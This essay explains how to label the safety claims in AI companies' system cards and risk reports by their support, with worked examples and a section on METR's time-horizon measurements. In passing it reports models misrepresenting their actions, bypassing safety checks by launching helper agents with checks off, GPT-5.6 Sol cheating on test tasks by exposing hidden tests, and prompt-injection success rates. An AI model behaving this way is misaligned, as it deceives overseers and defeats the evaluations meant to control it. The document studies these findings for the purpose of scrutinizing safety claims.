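# What the safety claims of AI companies rest on: measurement, declaration, outside attestation or nothing

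## The documents and the four kinds of support

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish three main types of documents about the harm those models could do and the precautions against it. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model. It covers the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. A risk report is a company's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose, and it does not depend on the release of any one model.

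Each document makes many separate claims, with different kinds of support. Some claims rest on a test result the company reports, some on the company's own word, and some on the word of an outside body. For others, a reader can find no support. This classification is a reading aid and has no official standing.

### Where the documents came from

The earliest forerunner of these documents is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each trained model they release. They worried mainly that models made more errors for some groups than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that such systems erred disproportionately on darker-skinned women. Users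 had discovered such faults only after release. A model card would therefore list the model's intended uses, the data used to test it, and its performance for different groups, such as those defined by age, sex or skin type. The paper included sample cards for a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues expected the cards to be read by policymakers, organizations choosing a model and people affected by one, as well as by developers. Their proposal allowed companies to keep proprietary training techniques secret.

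The use of model cards spread. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on model downloads. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, traces the change from "model" to "system" card to Meta, which argued that risk arises in the whole product, including its training data and application. Meta has published 22 system cards, many on how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. OpenAI and Anthropic use "system card" for reports on their most advanced models. Google mostly keeps "model card", and Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note.

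The documents soon grew well beyond two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, is 319 pages long, according to the blog review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, came out in September and covers seven areas in about 210 pages, including cyberattacks and the model's own welfare. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.) Companies also edit the cards after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and on September 9 added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

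Safety frameworks have a separate origin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and other companies use "frontier safety framework" or "AI risk management framework". Stelling and colleagues think the core of a good framework is a set of if-then rules: if a model reaches a given level of danger, the company must have safeguards of a given strength in place, and it must pause if it cannot supply them. Most of the published frameworks are looser and attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps like pausing.

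Risk reports are the newest of the three. Anthropic tried the form in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025). It cut text from the public version that might help people misuse AI or that was commercially sensitive, but METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, saw the full version. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the current version of its policy, and the company expects to issue one every three to six months. A risk report goes further than a system card by weighing safeguards and security along with the models' abilities, covering models used only internally, and giving each category of danger an overall rating, such as "very low but not negligible".

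The August edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model more capable than Mythos 5. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use Model 2 heavily and that the company has no plans to release it. System cards accompany releases, so without risk reports a model like that could easily go undocumented. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a comparable document from outside the companies, produced with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

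### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's "High" level in biology resembles CB-1 and applies to a model that can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's next level is "Critical". In cybersecurity, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each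 step. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it.

These are descriptions in words, such as "can stand in for a scarce expert", so someone has to judge whether a model's test scores meet them. For CB-1, Anthropic set scores on individual tests that it would consider notable: 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and 0.221, the average expert score, on VCT, a virology test with images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the tasks and 0.58 on VCT. Another test asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, which fell short of even the "low concern" mark. Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

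In the executive summary of the same card, Anthropic states more firmly that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. A few pages later, the company finds this "difficult to say with full confidence" and explains that it has conservatively treated earlier, weaker models as having them. The firmer wording isn't self-serving, since it makes the model look more dangerous. But "has reached the threshold" and "we treat it as having reached the threshold" are different claims, and only the second is a decision the company can simply make. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) keeps the two separate. OpenAI applied the safeguards for "High" biological capability as a precaution while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the way the threshold describes.

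Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. "Below the threshold" therefore refers to the threshold as it was worded on a particular date.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability in a test. It matters because test scores are more likely to understate ability than to overstate it. A model that completes a hard task without having seen the answer has shown it can do the task, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts, withheld a useful tool or given up early. A score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measure of the model's full ability, and a company that claims its model is below a threshold has to show that it tried hard to get the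 model to exceed it.

Safety training itself gets in the way. Companies teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and a test of weapons knowledge consists of dangerous requests, so a well-behaved model can score badly for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. In the human-run exercises, participants generally used that version with extended thinking, web search and research tools. Even so, it occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, which Anthropic believes did not significantly affect its conclusions. (The card is not quite consistent on this point. Two pages before describing the helpful-only version, it has all evaluations in the section running on the final model.)

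The user's expertise also matters. When Anthropic's STEM fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, they found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

### Four kinds of statement

The documents mix statements that a reader would check in quite different ways. Anthropic's September card has examples of each.

| Kind of statement | What it is about | Example |
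|---|---|---|
| Result | What a test or count produced | Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on VCT |
| Conclusion | What the company infers about ability or risk | Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold |
| Practice | What the company does or has done | Anthropic runs real-time classifiers, programs that screen conversations for weapons-related content |
| Promise | What the company will do | Anthropic will regularly test its models against its catastrophic-risk thresholds and publish the findings |

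Another team with access to the model and the test could repeat a result. A conclusion needs an argument as well as results, and short summaries often give the conclusion first. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and refers readers to the full card for more information.

A company's practices are hard to see from outside. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had admitted a lapse in its August risk report. For eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic published its February risk report during those months and listed "real-time classifier guards" in the summary among the protections on its strongest models, but readers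 could not have learned about the contractors from that entry.

A promise can't be measured when a company makes it. After one model got worse at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that it would "follow up with a fix", but gave no date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contain a more exact promise. In February 2026, the company promised to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its weapons classifiers, one that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. In October it announced that it had done so. That announcement is a claim of fact and needs its own support.

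### Four kinds of support

Two claims about the same subject, such as company practice, can differ in their support. Anthropic writes in the September card that its monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety checks, or launching helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That claim comes with a count. Anthropic also writes that it conducts due diligence on its training data, but offers nothing to support this.

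A claim rests on *measurement* when the document reports the result of a test or count and at least outlines the method. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove, such as missing network access, and counted how often a model misrepresented its reasoning or its actions. The rate was 17% for gpt-5-thinking and 47% for its predecessor, o3.

In a *declaration*, the company gives its own word and says who judged the matter or how, but shows no result that settles it. In the same card, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main had done worse than the older GPT-4o, by a statistically significant margin, on a test category for exploitative sexual content. It added that its researchers had manually reviewed the outputs and found them to be of low severity. OpenAI did not report how many outputs they read or give a scale for severity.

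An *attestation* is an outside body's statement, in its own name, of what it tested or reviewed and what it found. An attestation can contradict the company. Anthropic argued in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The terms of such reviews also matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic's statement in its September summary that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment is not by itself an attestation, because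 it comes from Anthropic.

An *unsupported claim* is one for which the document gives no result, no outside statement and no account of how the company knows. For example, OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 card that its data processing includes "rigorous filtering" to reduce potential risks. It names some of its tools, a moderation program and safety classifiers, which explains how the filtering works but not how anyone established that it is rigorous. A claim counts as a declaration only if the document explains how the company judged it to be true.

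A declaration gives an outsider something specific to ask about, which an unsupported claim does not, though readers must take both on trust. An outsider can ask OpenAI which researchers reviewed the outputs and what they counted as severe. The phrase "rigorous filtering" doesn't indicate whether anybody checked the filtering, so an outsider would have to ask that first.

None of these labels establishes whether a claim is true. OpenAI's filtering may well be rigorous. Measurements can also change with the method. When Anthropic updated its version of VCT, two older models changed places, with Opus 5 going from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider differences of that size meaningful, which seems right, so the ranking of those two models on VCT carries almost no information.

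### Who relies on the documents

Laws in the European Union and California now refer to safety frameworks, so regulators have to read them. Stelling and colleagues also count investors as readers, along with firms that build products on the models and may inherit the liability. They think current frameworks work better for a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe how buyers such as banks and healthcare providers can use the performance reported in a system card to estimate how likely a system is to fail at their kind of work and decide where a person should check its output. This only works with measurements, because a buyer can check whether a test resembles its own use of the model, but a company's assurance gives it nothing to compare.

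Other researchers depend on the documents because they often cannot run the tests themselves, especially if the model is never released outside the company. But the companies that write the documents have products to sell. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house and also decided whether to launch the model. The summary of its February risk report ends with the company's belief that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep Anthropic in a position to do a number of potentially beneficial things. That may be correct, but it is Anthropic's own judgment about whether it should continue, and no benchmark could settle it.

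## How to label a claim, step by step

Each label applies to a single claim, but one sentence in a system card often contains several. In one sentence of its September summary, Anthropic assesses the risk from automated AI research as low, says the model is well below its own researchers and engineers, and says the model's effect on the pace of internal research is in line with current trends. These three claims need separate labels, because the model could be well below Anthropic's engineers and still speed up research more than the trend predicts.

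### The procedure

Two people who follow these steps on the same page should mostly reach the same labels.

1. Split the sentence. If one part could be false while the rest stayed true, it is a separate claim. Write down which model or product each claim is about, and under what conditions.
2. Name the type of statement: result, conclusion, practice or promise.
3. Search the document for support, including its tables and appendices, and note the page.
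4. Assign the first label that fits, in this order: attestation, measurement, declaration, unsupported. For measurement, the reported result has to settle the claim.
5. Record separately what support the wording and placement suggest to someone who reads only that sentence. A bare statement may suggest none.
6. Compare the two. If the wording suggests stronger support than the document contains, mark the claim as having an overstated basis. Measurement and attestation both count as stronger than declaration, and declaration as stronger than no support.

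*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) also begins by establishing what a claim is about before looking at the evidence. Readers who skip this step can seriously misread a claim. For example, Anthropic reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts to slip malicious instructions into coding tasks given to Fable 5.1. But when a request triggers Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in this test. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore a measurement of the product, and Anthropic didn't present it as a measurement of the model.

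In step 5, what a claim appears to rest on depends largely on its verbs. "Scored" and "reduced" suggest measurement, "we believe" suggests a declaration, and "external testing" suggests attestation. An assurance in the middle of a list of scores can also look like another score. It's best if a second person does this step without seeing the label, because someone who already knows that the evidence is thin will tend to find the wording too strong.

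The marks from step 6 give a rate for a whole document:

overstatement rate = overstated declarations ÷ all declarations

If a card contains 40 declarations and the wording of 10 suggests measurement or attestation, the rate is 25%. The rate leaves out unsupported claims, so their number should appear next to it. Otherwise a company could lower its rate by deleting the explanations from its overstated declarations, which would turn them into unsupported claims.

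### The weakest necessary step

Conclusions are harder to label than results because they combine several things. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power handle this with safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the practice to AI, using an established structure called claims-arguments-evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artifact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

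Suppose a company claims that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, and its evidence is a low score on a virology test. The argument linking the two has to be roughly that a model that could help a novice would score higher, and that the testers drew out everything the model could do. Companies often leave this argument unwritten, although the score doesn't support the claim without it.

A conclusion takes the label of its weakest necessary step. Both the evidence and the argument count as steps, and a step is necessary if the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Readers have to fill in any necessary step the company left out, because otherwise a company could get a better label by hiding its reasoning. If two lines of argument would each be enough alone, the conclusion takes the better of their two labels. A conclusion that needs one measured step and one attested step is labeled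 measurement, because the outside body vouched for only part of it.

The rule catches a common kind of exaggeration. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), recommends asking what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. A test of arithmetic accuracy can support the claim that a model works as a calculator, but it is poor evidence that the model is intelligent. The brief's main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that companies often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. A GPQA score is a measurement, but the claim that a model "reasons like a graduate student" is at best a declaration, since only the company's word connects the score to the ability.

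This rule is strict. Someone has to judge whether test scores meet a capability threshold, so nearly every conclusion about a threshold is labelled a declaration. A conclusion backed by eight tests then gets the same label as one backed by a committee's opinion. Keeping the labels of the separate steps alongside the conclusion's label preserves that difference. Samadi handles a related problem by scoring how well a document sets out a claim separately from how much confidence the evidence deserves. A careful document that relies on secret evidence can then score well on the first and badly on the second.

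Lee and colleagues let their categories of claim, argument and evidence overlap, which suits people building a safety case. But anyone counting claims needs to assign each one to a single class.

### Hard cases

Some conclusions draw on mixed results, such as Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the threshold for standing in for scarce weapons experts. Biology experts who used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, and no biology or chemistry expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. In another exercise, though, teams of biologists and AI experts used the model to plan a defense of crops against an engineered fungus. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. That suggests the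 model can make up for much missing expertise, at least in this scenario.

Each of those results is a measurement. Anthropic's verdict is that the remaining weaknesses keep the model from replacing scarce talent "in our estimation". This is a declaration, because Anthropic had to decide how much each result mattered. It isn't overstated, because Anthropic words it as a judgment.

When outsiders test a model, the label depends on who publishes the finding. Payment by the company doesn't change the label (firms also pay the accountants who audit them), though a reader should note it. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model and that it scored 57.8% on the virology test VCT, the highest score SecureBio had observed. Because OpenAI is reporting the result, this is a measurement with an outside tester. It would be an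 attestation if SecureBio published the finding itself. OpenAI also reports that four private organizations found no jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that met its criteria for severity. This can't count as an attestation either, because OpenAI doesn't name the organizations in that passage.

Whether the company edited the outside body's findings matters more than whether it paid for them. The label is attestation if the outside body publishes under its own name and readers can find out what the company was able to change, as with METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report. The label should include a note on what the company could change. If the company rewrote the findings, or nobody will say whether it did, the text counts as the company's own.

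Redaction can remove a detail or the result itself. OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to attack a widely used browser without expert guidance. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI withholds the browser's name because the flaws may still be unfixed, but it gives the result and outlines the method, so the claim still rests on measurement.

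OpenAI's section on safeguards, by contrast, is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The summary includes some test results, but the claim that the safeguards are sufficient is a declaration, because it rests on the leadership's judgment and on details the public can't see. Samadi's scoring gives partial credit for redacted evidence when the company explains what it withheld and why, and little or none for work that never appears in the document. The labels can draw the same distinction by treating a claim as a declaration when the company describes a withheld test and as unsupported when it only alludes to internal evidence.

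Sometimes the support for a claim is in another document. Anthropic writes in the September card that its protections make catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible, and it refers readers to the August risk report for the reasons. The main label should describe only the document in hand, since readers will differ in how long they search elsewhere. In the card, this claim is a declaration because Anthropic lists the protections and says it believes they are enough. A second label, in its own column, can record what a reader finds after following the reference. A reference to a document the public can't see counts as a redaction.

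### A worked example: the manipulation threshold

Anthropic has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from end to end with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

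To test for this, Anthropic put a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on simulated social media platforms, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking the response. The model had to run a campaign of several weeks despite account bans and posting limits. In one scenario its goal was to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it was to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the hardest level. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 on voter suppression and 28.5 on polarization. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 24.0 and 23.5.

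In the summary of the card, Anthropic writes that the model "scored within the range associated with our Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". It adds that the test appears saturated and used simulated targets, and that it therefore classes the result as inconclusive. Together with the fuller account later in the card, the passage yields these labels:

| Claim | Type | Label | Wording suggests | Overstated basis |
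|---|---|---|---|---|
| The helpful-only version scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 | Result | Measurement | Measurement | No |
| The scores fall within the range associated with Tier 2 | Conclusion | Declaration | Measurement | Yes |
| The test appears saturated | Conclusion | Declaration | Declaration | No |
| The targets were simulated users | Practice | Declaration | Declaration | No |
| Tier 2 is inconclusive for this model | Conclusion | Declaration | Declaration | No |
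| The fully trained versions refused the tasks | Result | Declaration | Measurement | Yes |
| Anthropic is continuing to improve its mitigations | Practice | Unsupported | None | No |

Readers are most likely to dispute the second row. Anthropic compares a score with a range but doesn't give the range in the section. It refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Opus 5, for the method and to its compliance framework for the tiers. If either document gives the range, the second label, the one for support elsewhere, would change to measurement. The range matters because the scores are close together. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic placed that model "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". The September card lists Opus 5 at 23.5 and 26.0. If both cards refer to the same threshold, only 2.5 points on the polarization scenario separate a model well below it from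 a model within its range.

The other overstated claim is reassuring. Anthropic writes that the fully trained versions, which have the usual safety training, refused to engage with the tasks. "Refused" sounds like a test result, and it would be one if Anthropic had reported how many times it tried.

A test is saturated when it has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Anthropic considers this test saturated because the model performed at or near the ceiling of what the simulation can measure. Scores near the ceiling don't show that the last few points carry no information, and Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 still differed by at least five points in each scenario. Anthropic may be right, but its conclusion depends on its judgment.

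The verdict doesn't need that step. Tier 2 depends partly on effects on real people, and Claude played the people in the test, so no score could have shown that the model reached Tier 2. This is a more basic problem than saturation. A low score could still have shown that the model fell short, because a model that can't run the campaign fails the definition whatever its effect on people.

Two of the passage's five declarations are overstated, so its overstatement rate is 40%. The sample is too small to support any conclusion about the card as a whole.

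Labels also don't show how a company acts when it is uncertain. Anthropic says it doesn't believe the model has "conclusively surpassed" Tier 2. It was also uncertain about CB-1, but treated the model as having reached that threshold. One question in Samadi's framework is what decision follows from each threshold claim, and the manipulation passage contains little on that beyond continued work on mitigations and a new test.

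### A comparable passage from OpenAI

OpenAI reports a similar comparison in the GPT-6 Astra card and gives both the score and the threshold. The task was to predict how well three newly characterized bat coronaviruses would enter cells carrying versions of the ACE2 protein from 35 mammals. OpenAI scored the predictions against unpublished laboratory measurements. Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version scored 0.45, against an "indicative threshold" of 0.75. The claim that Astra scored below 0.75 rests on measurement, and anyone can check the comparison.

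Whether 0.75 is the right threshold is a separate claim. OpenAI writes that the threshold was difficult to set and that it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't report the experts' answers, so the claim is a declaration, though the word "preliminary" keeps it from being overstated. OpenAI also acknowledges that the task is less directly relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands for. Concluding from the 0.42 that Astra is not dangerously good at designing viruses requires assuming both that the threshold is right and that the task is an adequate substitute for the design problem, so this conclusion is also a declaration.

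Elsewhere in the card OpenAI comes closer to Anthropic's wording. Astra scored 78.05% on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which works out at 32 solved. The card describes this result as "still being below our indicative threshold for High capability". It doesn't state the threshold in that sentence, so a reader has to look for it in the accompanying chart. If the chart doesn't show it either, the claim is a declaration, even though it reads like a measurement.

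OpenAI used a counterpart to "inconclusive" in an announcement about its cybersecurity testing, where it concluded that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Like "not conclusively surpassed", this is a declaration that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. But "cannot rule out" leaves the company to show that the model is below the threshold, while "not conclusively surpassed" leaves someone else to show that it is above.

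### Agreement between readers

A labeling procedure is useful only if different people get similar answers from it. The simplest check is the share of claims on which two readers agree, but this can mislead. If nearly every claim in a document is a declaration, two careless readers who write "declaration" every time will agree almost perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

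alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of claims that the two readers labeled differently. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all the labels the two readers assigned would differ. Alpha is 1 when the readers agree on every claim, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and below 0 when they agree less often than that. The claims and labels in this table are invented.

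| Invented claim | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused 388 of 400 harmful requests | Measurement | Measurement |
| Attacks succeeded in 12 of 2,000 attempts | Measurement | Measurement |
| The model scored 61% on 200 chemistry questions | Measurement | Measurement |
| The model scored below our internal threshold | Measurement | Declaration |
| Our safety board judged the remaining risk acceptable | Declaration | Declaration |
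| Our staff read the flagged outputs and found no serious harm | Declaration | Declaration |
| Our biologists compared the model with the last one and saw no added danger | Declaration | Declaration |
| We filter our data to a high standard, using classifiers | Declaration | Unsupported |
| An outside laboratory states in its own report that the filter held | Attestation | Attestation |
| Our security is excellent | Unsupported | Unsupported |

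The readers differ on two claims out of ten, so observed disagreement is 0.20. Together they used 20 labels: 7 measurements, 8 declarations, 2 attestations and 3 unsupported. The chance that two labels drawn from these 20 match is (7×6 + 8×7 + 2×1 + 3×2) ÷ (20×19), or 106 ÷ 380, which is about 0.28. Expected disagreement is therefore about 0.72, and alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.72. (That the last two figures are the same is a coincidence.)

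Now suppose the readers again agreed on eight claims out of ten, but all eight were declarations. On each of the other two, one reader wrote "declaration" and the other "measurement". Of the 20 labels, 18 would be declarations, expected disagreement would fall to about 0.19, and alpha would be about −0.06. Raw agreement would still be 80%, but the readers would have shown no ability to tell the two classes apart.

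Krippendorff advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing no more than tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. The invented readers' alpha falls in the tentative range. They disagreed because they applied two rules differently, one on whether a comparison with an undisclosed threshold counts as a measurement, and the other on whether naming a tool explains how the company knows the tool works. Reader B applied both rules correctly under the procedure above.

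Anyone who compares companies this way, as published audits of company claims do, should calculate alpha separately for the label and for the support the wording suggests. Alpha for the suggested support is likely to be lower, because it depends on how each reader interprets the wording. The readers need to agree on a list of split claims before they start, since alpha can only compare labels for the same items. If alpha is low, they should find the rule that caused the disagreement, rewrite it, and test it on claims neither has seen.

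## Claims that rest on measurement

A company can report a number accurately and still show very little. The claims that number can support depend on the model version, the task set, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the comparison group and the uncertainty. When a document leaves one of these out, readers have to guess it, and a wrong guess can reverse the conclusion.

### What a reported result must state

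METR's time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI ability, depends on all six. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The fitted chance of success on a task of length t is

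p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, and h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. This doesn't mean it can work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would.

A claim that names the model version also has to give the settings used in the test. On September 22, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. The card had been public for 19 days by then.

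A score measures performance only on the kinds of tasks tested. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. If a company reported "a time horizon of five hours" without naming the tasks, readers couldn't tell which kind of work the model could do.

To draw out a model's abilities, METR chooses a scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) using a small set of practice tasks, then tests the model on a larger, separate set. Without details of the scaffold and how it was chosen, a reader can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a poor scaffold.

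The scoring rule affects the result even when nobody cheats. METR scores its tasks with automatic checks, and it found that models do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole. The choice of curve also affects the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved no tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

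METR sets the length of each task by how long it takes a comparison group of people. They have about five years' experience on average and lack the background a regular employee would have for the task. METR ignores their failed attempts when it sets the length. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted those attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer from the same model results.

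METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Quoting the estimate without the interval makes it look far more precise than METR reported.

A measured rate of zero is also uncertain. No attack against Fable 5.1 succeeded on 369 coding requests, but that doesn't rule out a true success rate of up to about 0.8%, since at that rate 369 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Even this limit assumes that the requests were independent and typical of real attacks. For similar reasons, measuring high reliability takes a lot of testing. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

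### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

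METR then had to decide how to score those attempts. The same runs gave three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a problem. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, though nobody knows whether it could have. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

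METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's abilities. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The tasks were also too short. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and according to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. Two of the estimates exceed that limit, as does much of the interval around the third.

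Publishing one figure with its interval would not have solved the problem, because the interval for the standard method, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other estimates. METR calculates its intervals by resampling, which shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample of tasks, but not with a different rule about cheating.

METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The 11.3-hour figure was not part of METR's reasoning, though a reader who saw it beside the conclusion could easily assume it was.

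The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation, but a large systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These weaknesses matter for safety frameworks because a capability threshold applies to one model at one moment, where the measure is least reliable.

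METR has since extended the test. Its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) includes tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of them can't be checked automatically. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such a task has no answer key for a model to cheat from, but its score depends on the people who judge it.

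### Comparing attack success rates

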